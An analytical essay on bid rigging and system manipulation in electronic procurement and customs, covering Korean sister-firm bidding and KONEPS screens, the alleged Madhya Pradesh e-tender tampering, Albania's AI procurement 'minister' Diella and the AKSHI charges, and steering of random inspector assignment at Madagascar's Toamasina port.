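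In May 2026 South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission, fined two firms for rigging bids in tenders to inspect the underwater parts of bridges and dams. According to Asia Business Daily's *‘Competitors in Name Only’ Sweep Bids for Six Years*, the chief executive of one firm owned 54% of it and, together with relatives, 97.5% of the other. The chief executive set the general level of the bids, a manager worked out the prices, and each firm submitted a different price so that at least one would fall within the winning range. The firms also swapped employees on paper as the work required. They won all 16 tenders they entered between January 2016 and June 2022.

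Two well-placed bids only partly explain that record. With a two-in-three chance of winning each tender, the firms would win 16 in a row about once in 650 tries, so they probably faced few serious rivals. The sister firm's bid may also have kept tenders from failing for lack of competition. The KFTC's finding that the scheme shut out third parties who might have come in after a failed tender suggests this.

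The fines came to 30 million won, or 3.5% of the contracts' 855 million won value. If the owner made a 10% profit and the second firm doubled the number of wins, the scheme would have earned about 43 million won extra. That is more than the fines, so the scheme would have been profitable even if the owner had been certain of getting caught. A ban from bidding would hurt more. From January 2027, the KFTC will look back ten years instead of five when it identifies repeat offenders, and it will need four penalty points instead of five to request a ban, according to *반복적인 담합행위 업체 공공입찰 제한 강화한다* (현, 2026). But an owner who has set up a second firm can presumably set up a third, unless the ban also applies to the owner personally.

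The trick also works with far more than two firms, which Koreans call "swarm bidding". Linked bidders have also turned up on India's national portal. In July 2026 Korea's Public Procurement Service, which runs KONEPS, changed its rules on bid deposits for goods to keep out paper companies and the brokers behind them, according to 이데일리's *페이퍼컴퍼니 등 불공정 조달업체 뿌리 뽑는다* (2026). A deposit is a sensible remedy because it adds a cost to each extra bid.

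### Borrowed certificates and fingerprints

An owner without a second firm can borrow another firm's digital certificate, which lets whoever holds it bid in that firm's name. A broker with ten certificates could submit bids covering the whole range of likely floors.

The Public Procurement Service tried to stop this in 2010 by checking bidders' fingerprints from April and blocking bids made through remotely controlled computers from July. It believed these measures had completely closed off proxy bidding, but conceded that it had little power over agreements firms made outside the system, according to the trade magazine 설비건설's *나라장터부정활용원천차단∙불법입찰 상시감시체제돌입* (2010).

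It therefore also changed how it scored groups of bidders for signs of collusion. A score of 60 out of 100 made a firm a suspect.

| Sign of collusion | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding from the same computer | 45 | 30 |
| Bidding from the same internet address | 40 | 30 |
| Entering the same tenders | 15 | 40 |

Under the old points, firms that shared an office and entered the same tenders but used separate computers could score at most 55 and avoid being flagged. Under the new points they could score 70. Firms that also took separate offices could still score no more than 40. The system also needed at least three suspects in an ordinary goods or services tender, and six in a works tender, before it flagged anything.

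A pair like the two inspection firms might therefore have passed all these checks, though Asia Business Daily does not identify the electronic system used for their tenders. Each firm had its own bidding manager, who could have given a genuine fingerprint at a separate computer. A fingerprint shows who submitted a bid but not who decided the price. If owners responded to the 2010 checks by replacing borrowed certificates with real sister firms, that would be displacement, but a case that began six years later can't show that they did.

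Another of the 2010 controls depended on data from outside the system. Auditors had found that 697 ineligible firms, for example suspended ones, had won 1,740 works contracts worth 285.3 billion won through KONEPS. From October 2010 the system blocked such firms automatically, but it could block a suspended firm only if local officials had entered the suspension, which the law did not then require.

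### When the bids move the target

Italy long awarded many public works by a related formula. In *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (2016), the economists Timothy Conley and Francesco Decarolis study auctions in which the winning bid is the one closest to an average of the bids left after the most extreme are dropped. Governments use such rules because they fear that the lowest bidder will do bad work or go bankrupt.

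Under the Italian formula, extra bids not only cover more possible outcomes but also move the average that decides the winner. Suppose the rule uses a plain average and four independent firms offer discounts of 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%. A fifth firm that offers 16% loses, because the average is 12.4%. If its owner adds two more firms that offer 20% and 23%, the average rises to 15%, and the 16% bid is now the closest. In Korea's draw, however, bidders can't pull the reference price towards their own bids, because they don't know which price is behind which number. The Italian formula therefore rewards groups more strongly. The group in this example saves the government money, since the winning discount rises from 12% to 16%. The damage would come later, if firms survive because they belong to a group rather than because they build well.

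Conley and Decarolis developed two statistical tests for groups of colluding bidders. One checks whether certain firms enter the same auctions more often than comparable firms picked at random, and the other checks whether their bids shift the average more than chance would explain. The tests performed well on auctions in which the cartels were already known. Comparing firms with a random group improves on the Korean score, which counted shared tenders, because honest road builders in the same town will naturally bid for the same roads.

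For South Korean public works worth between 10 and 30 billion won, many firms bid close to the expected average, and the government plans to give more weight to building ability (김, 2026, *평균가 맞추기 막는다…'100억~300억 공공공사'에 기술형 적격심사 도입*). Firms had come to rely on estimating agencies for their prices, and when bids were identical, a draw decided the winner (김, 2026, *공공공사 동일가격 투찰 69%까지 급증…견적대행사 낀 '로또 낙찰'*). Ten firms that buy the same advice will submit the same price without any agreement among them, and a screen for identical bids will flag them just as it would a cartel. The new rule would also return some judgement about quality to officials, which carries its own risks.

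### What transparency lets a cartel see

Gaming a formula increases an owner's chance of winning, but a conventional cartel tries to raise the price. Its main problem is cheating by its own members. Suppose firms A, B and C agree to take turns, and it is A's turn to win at 97. B has promised to bid 99 but bids 96 and wins. If the platform publishes every bidder's name and price, A and C know at once that B cheated and can undercut it in the next few tenders. That threat makes B more likely to keep its promise. If A learns only that it lost, it can't tell whether B cheated or an outsider won, so cheating is more tempting.

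The OECD warned in 2026 that the open, standard procedures that restrain officials can also give cartels more to observe. More discretion gives a cartel less to observe but creates more opportunities for corruption. It doesn't always hinder cartels, though, because vague specifications and a lack of objective criteria can help them as well as corrupt officials.

The OECD favours publishing clear procedures and giving all firms equal access to tender documents, but is cautious about quick, detailed disclosure of who bid what. It still recommends electronic procurement at every stage where possible, with anonymous questions and no public opening of bids. Limiting disclosure also deprives outsiders of data. Transparency International Ukraine could hardly have found the rejected coal bids without Prozorro's detailed records. Publishing names and prices after a delay might keep much of the benefit,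 although a cartel willing to wait could still use the information.

Conventional cartels can involve large sums. In January 2026 prosecutors indicted eight companies and 11 current and former staff over 145 tenders for gas-insulated switchgear, which cuts off dangerous currents at substations. The buyer was the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), which uses its own purchasing system rather than KONEPS. Prosecutors allege that from 2015 to 2022 the companies, which held about 90% of the market, agreed on winners and shared prices (Kim, 2026, *Hyosung, HD Hyundai Electric and others to stand trial over KEPCO bid-rigging*). The tenders were worth 677.6 billion won, nearly 800 times as much as the inspection contracts, and the alleged illegal gain was at least 160 billion won.

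Even if the allegations are true, they show little about KONEPS or its draw, because a few manufacturers that control nearly a whole market could have rigged the same tenders if they had been held on paper. There is also no evidence that KEPCO's disclosure of bids kept the alleged cartel together, although a cartel that lasted seven and a half years must have had some way to check on its members.

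### How BRIAS screens for cartels

The KFTC has screened tenders with its Bid Rigging Indicator Analysis System (BRIAS) since 2006. The system collects data from 16 electronic procurement systems and 1,042 public buyers, including KEPCO, according to Korea's note to the OECD. It scores tenders on the winning bid as a share of the reference price, the number of bidders, and whether the buyer restricted who could take part. Staff look more closely at tenders that score above a threshold.

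Over eight years, this work led to ten bid-rigging cases. In one, the KFTC fined five firms a total of 2.1 billion won in 2022 for rigging a KEPCO tender for manhole covers. Ten is not many for a system that covers more than a thousand buyers, but the count alone can't show whether Korea has few cartels, the indicators miss most of them, or the KFTC has too few investigators to follow up. It would help to know how many tenders BRIAS flagged and what share of those were rigged.

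The indicators also detect some kinds of rigging better than others. Prosecutors described winning bids in the switchgear tenders as abnormally high, which is what BRIAS measures. Where a floor keeps nearly every winning bid close to 88% of the reference price, a tender in which two sister firms bid will show a normal price, and the second firm's bid will make the tender look slightly more competitive.

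An upgrade to BRIAS planned for 2026 should close some of these gaps. The system has collected only final results, so it can't detect firms that deliberately let a tender fail and then win the repeat. The new version will record each round of bidding and every failed tender. It will also match similar products that buyers have filed under different codes, and look for firms that often bid together or have other links. The KFTC also wants a law requiring education offices to hand over bidding data on school meals, buses and uniforms, according to 이데일리's *급식·통학버스·교복 담합 옥죈다…교육청 입찰정보 제공 의무화 추진* (2026).

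### More rigging, or rigging that is easier to see

Bid rigging was a problem in Korea well before KONEPS. The finance ministry's 1999 plan raised the maximum ban for ringleaders from one year to two. It also abolished a type of tender reserved for builders with good records, because fewer competitors made collusion easier. The electronic system may still have made some kinds of rigging easier. Submitting ten bids from one desk takes less effort than delivering ten envelopes, and a fixed formula is easier to exploit than an unpredictable committee.

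The number of cases can't show whether rigging grew. If cartels rig 100 paper tenders a year and investigators catch 5% of them, there are five cases. If cartels rig 80 tenders a year after the switch, but computer logs help investigators catch 20%, there are 16 cases. Rigging would have fallen by a fifth while the number of cases more than tripled.

Enforcement has also been getting tougher, which will raise the number of cases even if bidders behave no differently. In June 2026 the Public Procurement Service referred two firms to the KFTC for agreeing on a winner, decoy bidders and prices in a waste-collection tender (Lee, 2026, *Korea's procurement agency cracks down on unfair bidding practices*). In September the Service announced that it would investigate suspicious firms without waiting for a complaint and double some rewards for informants (이데일리, 2026, *불공정 조달, 신고 없어도 조달청이 조사한다*).

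No study seems to have compared rigging before and after Korea's switch to electronic tenders. A good one would need a measure that doesn't depend on how hard investigators look. Researchers could use old company registers to count the paper and online tenders in which two bidders had the same owner. If public bodies joined KONEPS at different times, a comparison like the one in India and Indonesia could separate the system's effect from general trends. The count would require lists of losing bidders from the paper years, which may not survive.

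*빅데이터를 활용한 공공계약의 입찰참가자수 영향요인 분석* (최, 이 and 조, 2018) used about 4.35 million KONEPS contracts to study what determines the number of bidders. With the underlying computer logs, researchers could also test whether the fingerprint checks of 2010 stopped the rigging, by comparing groups of firms that had shared a computer before April 2010 with similar firms that had not. The groups' combined share of wins should have fallen if the checks worked, but if the groups kept winning from separate computers, the rigging had probably just become harder to detect.

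## Control of the software in Madhya Pradesh and Albania

Each of the two Korean inspection firms could submit a valid bid, so they did not need to break into the tender system. The people who run a platform may be able to do much more, such as read sealed bids or change a price. In Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, investigators alleged that somebody did this in nine tenders in 2018. In Albania, prosecutors accuse the leaders of the agency that built the country's AI "minister" of rigging the agency's own contracts. No court has convicted anyone in either case.

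### A warning on the screen

Madhya Pradesh adopted electronic tenders in 2006. A state corporation came to run the portal, and from 2013 the software firms Tata Consultancy Services and Antares Systems supplied and maintained it. Each bidder encrypted its bid with the public key of the official who would open the tender. In principle, nobody could read the bid before the opening time, when the official would unlock it with the matching private key.

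*Manohar M.N. vs The State Of Madhya Pradesh* (2019) sets out the prosecution's account of how the case began. In this ruling, the Madhya Pradesh High Court refused bail to an Antares executive without deciding whether the account was true. On 11 April 2018, officials were opening three tenders for the state water company when the computer displayed a message that the contents had been modified. Antares first blamed a technical fault, but later accepted in a report that someone had tampered with the bids. The corporation told Antares to check all tenders from January to April 2018, and the firm reported tampering in six more.

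A large engineering firm complained after reviewing some tenders it had narrowly lost, according to an Economic Times report relayed by IBTimes India.

The table shows the nine tenders, using the values in the High Court's ruling.

| Buyer | Tenders | Value (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| State water company | 3 | 17,690 |
| Water Resources Department | 2 | 11,350 |
| Public Works Department | 3 | 285 |
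| Road Development Corporation | 1 | 79 |
| Total | 9 | 29,403 |

The total was about $450 million at the time, and the five water tenders made up almost 99% of it. The road tender was worth about $1.2 million. If the same people altered all nine, changing one more tender may have taken little effort once they had access.

Other tenders could also have been tampered with. Antares was checking a system it maintained itself, and the tenders it reported showed the same kind of tampering as the first three, so it might have missed tampering by other methods. In 2019 investigators added 43 more tenders to the inquiry, according to The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper.

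### How to change a sealed bid

According to the prosecution, someone got into the portal through an old test account. In 2016 Antares had given several accounts to Osmo, a small IT firm, so that it could find out why the portal was slow. In June of that year, Osmo reported that it could not finish the job. Nearly two years later, someone used one of its accounts to create a dummy tender.

That person then connected to a staging server, which developers use to test changes before release. The server also had access to the live database, which India's national computer emergency team said it should not have had. The intruder copied the encrypted bids from a real tender into the dummy, which was set to open on 3 March 2018. On that date, the portal decrypted the bids and displayed every firm's price. The intruder entered a lower price for the favoured firm in a second dummy tender, let the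 portal encrypt it, and pasted the result over the firm's original bid.

This account does not explain how the portal could decrypt the copied bids, since copying a bid into another tender should not unlock it without the right official's private key. A separate money-laundering inquiry alleged that the companies had used the digital certificates of the officials who opened the tenders, which might explain it.

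Suppose two rivals bid 98 and 100 million rupees for a pipeline, and the favoured firm bids 103 million. Someone who can read all three bids changes the 103 to 97. The record now shows three bidders and a winning price below both rivals', with none of the usual warning signs, and the government appears to save a million. But the winner may be unable to build a sound pipeline for 97 million, and may make up the difference through poor work or contract changes. Or it may be the most efficient of the three and would have bid 85 million if it had feared losing, in which case the government pays 12 million more than it would have if nobody could read the other bids.

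Lewis-Faupel and colleagues suspected a very similar scheme under India's paper system and expected electronic tenders to stop it. If the prosecution's account is right, the scheme survived in Madhya Pradesh, but it needed someone who could get into the database instead of an official who held the bid envelopes.

The alleged intruders were also caught through the changes to files, which were the easiest part of the scheme to leave out. They could have read the bids before the deadline and passed the prices to a favoured firm, which could then have submitted a low bid in the normal way. The computer would have given no warning because no file would have changed.

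### Acquittals and an order to investigate again

The Economic Offences Wing, a unit of the state police, registered a case in April 2019 against officials of seven construction companies, government staff and unnamed politicians. The state had already cancelled the nine tenders, according to Business Standard's *MP EOW files cases in e-tender rigging case* (2019).

Six people stood trial: an official of the corporation that ran the portal, the Antares executive, three Osmo directors and a local businessman. In November 2022 a special court heard the last of 35 witnesses and acquitted all six, because the prosecution had not proved its charges, as The Pioneer reported.

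The acquittals leave open whether somebody else changed the bids. The warning message and Antares's second report are fairly good evidence that somebody did, particularly as the firm had good reason to prefer its first explanation. The evidence about who did it is weaker. A login identifies only the account, and several people may have known the password. The prosecution also told the High Court that only the corporation's official had access to the private network connection the intruder used, but then said that Antares used it for maintenance from its office in Bangalore.

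It was also unclear who was responsible for the portal's security. The Antares executive's lawyer said the corporation was, while the prosecution said the executive was. NewsClick's *E-tender Scam* (2018) reports that an internal inquiry by the corporation's managing director, Manish Rastogi, found that both software firms had been careless and were confused about which of them was responsible for what. The state government then moved Rastogi to another post, which opposition politicians called part of a cover-up. In Klitgaard's terms, the portal had given a few technicians a monopoly over the bids without making any of them clearly accountable.

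The money-laundering case failed as well. India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, suspected that tampering since 2016 had generated 800 billion rupees, about 27 times the value of the nine tenders. In *Criminal Petition No.634 of 2021* (2023), Justice M. Laxman of the Telangana High Court found no evidence for this wider suspicion. He quashed the proceedings against a director of one construction company, noting that the main accused had been acquitted and that the cancelled tender had brought the company no money. The Directorate had pointed to a 1 million rupee payment to Osmo, but the trial court did not believe it was for tampering. The Supreme Court later dismissed the Directorate's challenge, according to Indian Masterminds' *Supreme Court Dismisses ED's Plea*.

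The police also asked to close their remaining case, which covered several of the construction companies and officials. On 24 December 2024 a special judge refused and ordered them to investigate again. The judge told them to collect connection logs, tender logs and records from an internet provider, according to Free Press Journal's *Bhopal* (2024).

Accounts of what happened next differ. Free Press Journal's *Probe Into E-Tender Scam Has Restarted In Bhopal* reported that the chief minister told the state assembly the investigation had restarted. But Sharma (2025), in *Biggest Financial Scam Of MP!*, cited sources who said the police had done nothing in the six months after the order. Neither report mentions new charges. Some of the records the judge asked for would be from 2018 and may no longer exist.

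Weak logs are a problem elsewhere in India. The national auditor, the CAG, had told the state of Haryana that logs were missing from its tender portal, and the state agreed to fix this. The CAG's *Information System Audit of e-Procurement Project* found that the fault persisted. Without complete logs, misconduct by administrators is hard to detect, and those wrongly accused cannot prove their innocence.

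### Four bidders with one owner

A more recent case from Madhya Pradesh did not require access to a database. In September 2026 the Economic Offences Wing registered a case against four firms over the state social justice department's 2024 purchase of computers, printers and backup power supplies worth 109.9 million rupees. The department bought them through the Government e-Marketplace (GeM), India's national procurement portal. Four firms bid, and investigators say all four had the same owner, Free Press Journal reported. No court has ruled on the allegations.

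Investigators also say that the supplier changed the specifications and delivered poor-quality memory, processors and drives. It charged 11,247 rupees for each backup power supply, about three times the portal price of 3,754 rupees for the same product. This price comparison covers only one of the items.

In the Korean lottery, a second firm raised its owner's chance of hitting a random target. Here, extra firms would have served mainly to make an uncontested purchase look competitive. A monitor that counts bidders would have recorded four and would not have flagged the purchase.

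Investigators said the four firms' tax numbers, phone numbers and email addresses were linked. If the firms had registered with those details, a simple automatic comparison could have flagged them before the award. Whoever decides which checks a portal runs therefore has some power over which kinds of gaming succeed, even if they never handle a bid. The department could also have seen the cheap listing for the power supplies and questioned the price without new software.

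### Diella's promotion from chatbot to minister

Albania's government has promised more than a portal that ranks prices. Diella began as a chatbot in January 2025, and that September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister overseeing all public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

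There is no sign that Diella has judged a tender since. In November 2026, 14 months after the appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system and that Diella was being prepared to help with every stage. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the account of the speech by the government's Media and Information Agency, adds that people will still make the decisions. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) dates the presentation to 17 November.

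The timetable is unclear. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. But in the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, from October 2026, she said its use would begin that autumn.

Under the plans, Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to build a file on each business, so that firms would no longer have to collect certificates before bidding. It would also supervise the writing of specifications, the calculation of estimated values and the evaluation of bids, all of which officials in other countries have used to favour a supplier. If Diella did this work well, it could prevent kinds of favouritism that an ordinary electronic auction still allows. But a single system would then influence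 nearly every stage before the contract, and anyone who could secretly change its instructions would have more power than the alleged intruder in Madhya Pradesh.

Rama also gave figures to show that Albanian procurement had already improved. Procedures negotiated directly with a supplier, without prior notice, fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts drew a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Diella can't have caused these results, since it has not yet done the procurement work. The 2.4% is also a share of procedures rather than spending, and as in Ukraine, a small share of contracts can account for a much larger share of spending.

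### The charges against AKSHI's leaders

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. It also runs systems that hold sensitive government data and e-Albania, the website where citizens get public services. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors had AKSHI's director and deputy director placed under house arrest, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

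Prosecutors allege that the two officials belonged to a criminal group, led by two businessmen, that controlled who won AKSHI's contracts. They have investigated 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), prosecutors say the group chose winners in advance, inflated the value of tenders, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. Three other businessmen face accusations that include fake invoices and sham participation in tenders.

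A technology entrepreneur was allegedly kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The allegation comes from the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, as summarised in IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors also suspect that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.

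The case has moved slowly. By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials but had not indicted anyone. Police arrested one alleged leader in France that July and the other in Albania in August. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court rejected part of the prosecutors' requests. On 3 November the former director was still under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. Albania's High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to the judicial police twice a month, and she may not leave the country.

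None of these charges concerns a tender that Diella judged. According to IntelliNews, Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders either. The case therefore provides no evidence that anyone has tampered with Diella or that its judgements are biased, and it can't show whether an AI would do better or worse than an official.

The case does bear on Rama's promise that Diella could not be intimidated. The alleged threats were aimed at rival firms, and even an incorruptible evaluator can't help a bidder who is too frightened to bid or appeal. If the allegations about sham participation are true, some tenders may also have seemed more competitive than they were, which would make the low share of single bids less reassuring. Some of AKSHI's contracts were also state secrets, so outsiders had even less to check.

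It also matters who would control Diella. A group that captured AKSHI to rig €59 million of its contracts would have much more to gain from a system that influenced every public tender. According to Alfapress, the *New York Times* asked whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption, or feed it inaccurate data. Dr Hoxhaj, quoted in the article, said that only time would tell, but took some comfort that the government had not interfered in the AKSHI investigation. The charges make the question more pressing, though nobody has alleged that such tampering has happened.

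### Checking a system that gives advice

Changing a bid, as someone allegedly did in Madhya Pradesh, is fairly easy to detect if the portal is set up to do so. When a firm submits a bid, the portal can calculate a short code from the file, and even a tiny change would produce a different code. The firm and an outside auditor can each keep a copy of the code, so that they can prove it if an administrator alters the bid. Randomness can also provide a benchmark for detecting manipulation, as in Madagascar, where customs IT staff bypassed the random assignment of inspectors.

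It would be harder to tell whether someone had altered an AI system that helps write specifications or judge quality. There is no original to compare its advice with, and two honest experts might disagree about which ambulance is better. A dishonest designer could disguise a favour as one of the lawful choices that Bovens and Zouridis describe. For instance, giving slightly more weight to local experience might help one firm in hundreds of tenders and look reasonable in each.

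Albania's government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable. Auditors could submit pairs of identical bids under different company names and check whether Diella scores them differently. This would expose a crude instruction to favour a particular firm, but it would miss a specification that only that firm could meet. To detect that, auditors would also need to compare the winners before and after each change to the scoring rules. They would have to test the version that handles real tenders, because if the agency could prepare a separate copy for them, the audit would depend on the honesty of the people it was meant to check.

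## Random assignment of customs inspectors in Madagascar

Auditors can check a random draw more easily than an AI system's advice. At Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, the rules required customs software to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021; later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) found that some inspectors handled certain firms' declarations far more often than chance could explain. These pairings almost disappeared when customs handed the assignment to an outside body, but they returned about four months later by a different method.

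### Why software chooses the inspector

Importers pay tax on the value of their goods, so they have a reason to declare less than they paid. At Toamasina, nearly all of them hire a customs broker, who files the declaration. An inspector then checks it and can raise the value, report fraud and add a penalty. The inspector has a good deal of discretion because the right value for a container of shoes, for example, is often debatable. A dishonest inspector can accept a low value in return for part of the tax saved.

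Customs collects 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue. About 16 inspectors work at Toamasina, and each oversees the collection of roughly $17 million a year. They earn about $11,000 a year, or 21 times the country's GDP per person, plus a share of the fines they issue. But in a 2017 survey, only 6% of inspectors nationwide said that customs punished unethical behaviour. Brokers and inspectors also know each other socially, and many brokers used to work for customs or have hired former customs staff.

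Madagascar uses ASYCUDA, customs software that more than 100 countries have adopted. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body that developed it, lists fighting corruption among its aims. The software is supposed to send each new declaration to whichever inspector on duty has the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors therefore get more work, but otherwise the assignment is effectively random. The port manager can reassign a declaration if, for example, an inspector is ill.

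Random assignment helps only if some inspectors are more honest than others. Suppose four of 16 equally fast inspectors take bribes. A broker who could choose would always pick one of the four, but a random draw would assign one of them only a quarter of the time. If all 16 took bribes, the draw would make no difference.

### Finding pairs that meet too often

Suppose an inspector handles 6% of all declarations at the port in half a year, and one broker files 200. Under random assignment, the inspector should get about 12 of the broker's declarations, and would get more than 20 only about 1% of the time. If the inspector actually handled 40, that would be 20% of the broker's declarations instead of 6%. Chalendard and colleagues call the difference the excess interaction share:

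excess share = inspector's share of the broker's declarations − inspector's share of all declarations

Here it is 14 percentage points (0.20 − 0.06). The odds of getting 40 or more by chance are below one in ten billion.

The 6% is only an estimate of how much work the inspector would get under a fair draw, so the researchers simulated 1,000 plausible sets of inspectors' shares, with 10,000 random assignments for each. They flagged a pair only if its actual count exceeded 99% of the simulated counts in at least 99% of the sets.

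In an average half-year they flagged 23 of 690 pairs, whereas chance alone should have produced at most seven. The flagged pairs accounted for 10.3% of the 45,058 declarations in the sample, which ran from January 2015 to November 2017. The 10.3% includes some declarations that nobody steered. In the example, 12 of the 40 would probably have reached the same inspector anyway.

Work schedules could produce frequent pairings innocently, if a broker and an inspector were both busy on Mondays. A second method, which allowed for the day of the week, flagged 10.1% of declarations. The researchers also tested goods on which no tax was due, and goods that inspectors do not check because they come from trusted importers. Schedules should have affected these goods too, but nobody would pay to choose an inspector for them. The researchers flagged none of the untaxed goods and only 1% of those from trusted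 importers.

### Signs of a corrupt bargain

The declarations in flagged pairs looked suspicious before any inspector had seen them. They tended to cover goods with higher tax rates and list lower prices than other importers declared for similar products. An honest inspector should have examined them more closely.

Inspectors did the opposite. For every 10 points of excess share, they cleared declarations about four hours faster and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to report fraud, against an average of 8%. For the pair in the example, that would roughly halve the chance of a fraud report. The estimates account for each inspector's usual strictness and how each broker's declarations usually fared. They barely changed when the researchers also accounted for the inspector's workload or for how often the inspector and broker had dealt with each other before.

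Most of the steering seems to have happened inside the software, because its initial assignments were nearly as skewed as the final ones. The port manager's reassignments made the pattern slightly worse. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." An outside auditor found that staff were using the system's administrator account several times a day, when such accounts are normally used a few times a year, and noticed "suspiciously long queues" outside the office of the head of IT.

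Chalendard and colleagues think brokers bribed IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted, then shared the tax savings with that inspector. The researchers did not observe any bribes, but the port manager acknowledged that manipulation was common.

### What the scheme cost

To estimate the lost revenue, the researchers compared the tax paid with the tax that would have been due at prices recorded by the exporting countries, using container weights measured at the port. They found that losses rose with the excess share, and calculated:

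tax without the scheme = tax paid × exp(2.085 × excess share)

For the pair in the example, the multiplier is exp(2.085 × 0.14), or about 1.34, so a declaration that brought in $10,000 should have brought in $13,400. The average declaration in a flagged pair yielded $11,423 and would have yielded another $2,962 without the scheme, an increase of 26%. The port's total revenue would have been about 3% higher.

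These figures depend heavily on the choice of prices. With the typical prices that Malagasy importers declared, the increases were only 8% for flagged pairs and 0.9% overall. Those prices are probably too low, since many importers understate them. But the 26% may overstate what the government could have recovered, because a broker who lost a favourite inspector might have bribed another. The estimated effect also fell by nearly half when the researchers allowed for differences among inspectors, brokers and risk scores.

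In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. Yet inspectors with more suspicious pairings collected more tax per declaration, because the scheme steered valuable shipments to them. A manager who ranked inspectors by the tax they collected would have put some of the most corrupt near the top.

### An outside body takes over

After the researchers showed early results to the head of customs, the agency punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire, and suspended the head of IT. On 18 November 2017 it handed the assignment of inspectors to GasyNet, a public-private partnership that already assessed the risk of each declaration. GasyNet used its own software to pick inspectors at random. Flagged pairs, which had been getting more common, then fell to almost zero.

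The customs system automatically notified GasyNet each time a broker filed a declaration. About four months into the reform, customs IT staff worked out how to switch the notices off for short periods. GasyNet could not assign a declaration it did not know about, so customs still chose the inspector. Over the reform's first year, 1,275 of 17,736 declarations, or 7.2%, bypassed GasyNet in this way.

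GasyNet had a daily list of the declarations it had assigned, and customs had a list of those it had cleared. Any declaration that appeared only on the customs list had bypassed the draw. A routine comparison of the lists could have exposed the manipulation within days, but it came to light only in November 2018, about eight months after it began. As in the alleged tampering in Madhya Pradesh, people with access to the system could get around its rules, but in Madagascar an outside body had its own records.

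The withheld declarations support the researchers' explanation. They carried tax rates 8.8 percentage points higher than other declarations, and their declared prices were almost 20% lower relative to similar goods. An accidental software fault would be unlikely to select such declarations. The withheld declarations also went disproportionately to inspectors whom the same brokers had met too often before the reform. That correlation is weak, at 0.09, perhaps partly because some of the old inspectors had left.

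Only 36% of the withheld declarations belonged to flagged pairs. A low share is expected because switching off the notices withheld every declaration filed during that period, including those from brokers with no part in the scheme.

GasyNet's own random assignments provide an even better test of whether frequent contact made inspectors trust a broker and treat them leniently. Some inspectors and brokers were paired unusually often by chance, especially when strikes left fewer inspectors at work, but inspectors were not lenient in these cases. They gave the most favourable treatment to withheld declarations from brokers with whom they were paired too often.

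### How much of the gain survived

Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost 3% of revenue before the reform and 2.6% in its first year. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 3% includes tax lost through understated weights and the researchers had no reliable data on weights for the later period. The table leaves weights out of both periods. It also gives a rough displacement rate, the loss in the reform year divided by the loss before it. This rate assumes that the old method of steering no longer cost anything.

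| Prices used to estimate tax due | Loss per declaration before | Loss in reform year | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting countries' records | $236 (2.3%) | $281 (2.6%) | 1.2 |
| Typical Malagasy import prices | $97 (0.9%) | $95 (0.9%) | 1.0 |
| GasyNet's valuations | $114 (1.1%) | $34 (0.3%) | 0.3 |

Over the full year, about 70% of the gain remained when measured with GasyNet's valuations, but none remained with either of the broader sets of prices. GasyNet valued only a small number of high-risk declarations and sent its figures to the inspectors, who may have been more careful when an outsider had valued the goods. The broader estimates are therefore probably more reliable, though all three are crude.

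Tax per declaration rose in the first few months and then fell back, a change the yearly averages don't show. Since the year includes about four months with hardly any manipulation, the scheme may have cost more per month by the end of the year than it had before the reform.

Flagged pairs' share of declarations fell from about 10% to roughly 4% after the reform, going by the published percentages, so a count of those pairs alone would have suggested a great success. But based on exporting countries' prices, the withheld declarations in flagged pairs should have yielded 130% more tax than they did, compared with 20% for flagged pairs before the reform. Part of that increase comes from measurement, because the earlier group included more declarations that had reached the inspector by chance. The increase also suggests that the scheme had come to concentrate on the shipments where it saved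 the most tax.

The study had no comparison port, and customs punished staff at the same time as it changed the assignment, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. The method also can't detect brokers who bribe whichever inspector is randomly assigned. If such bribery became more common, the true displacement rate was higher than the measured one. Customs eventually stopped the manipulation with better IT infrastructure and kept random assignment by an outside body, but the study does not estimate how much revenue this saved.

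### The discretion that inspectors kept

Even when random assignment isn't manipulated, an inspector can still accept a declared value that is too low. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020), in *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, tested whether better information would limit this discretion. When GasyNet sent an inspector a detailed valuation, the chance of a fraud report rose by about 22 percentage points and tax revenue by about 5 points. Importers had declared values 37% below GasyNet's on average, so inspectors were still overlooking most of the gap. The valuations also had less effect when more than $10,000 of tax was at stake, which is when inspectors could expect the largest bribes.

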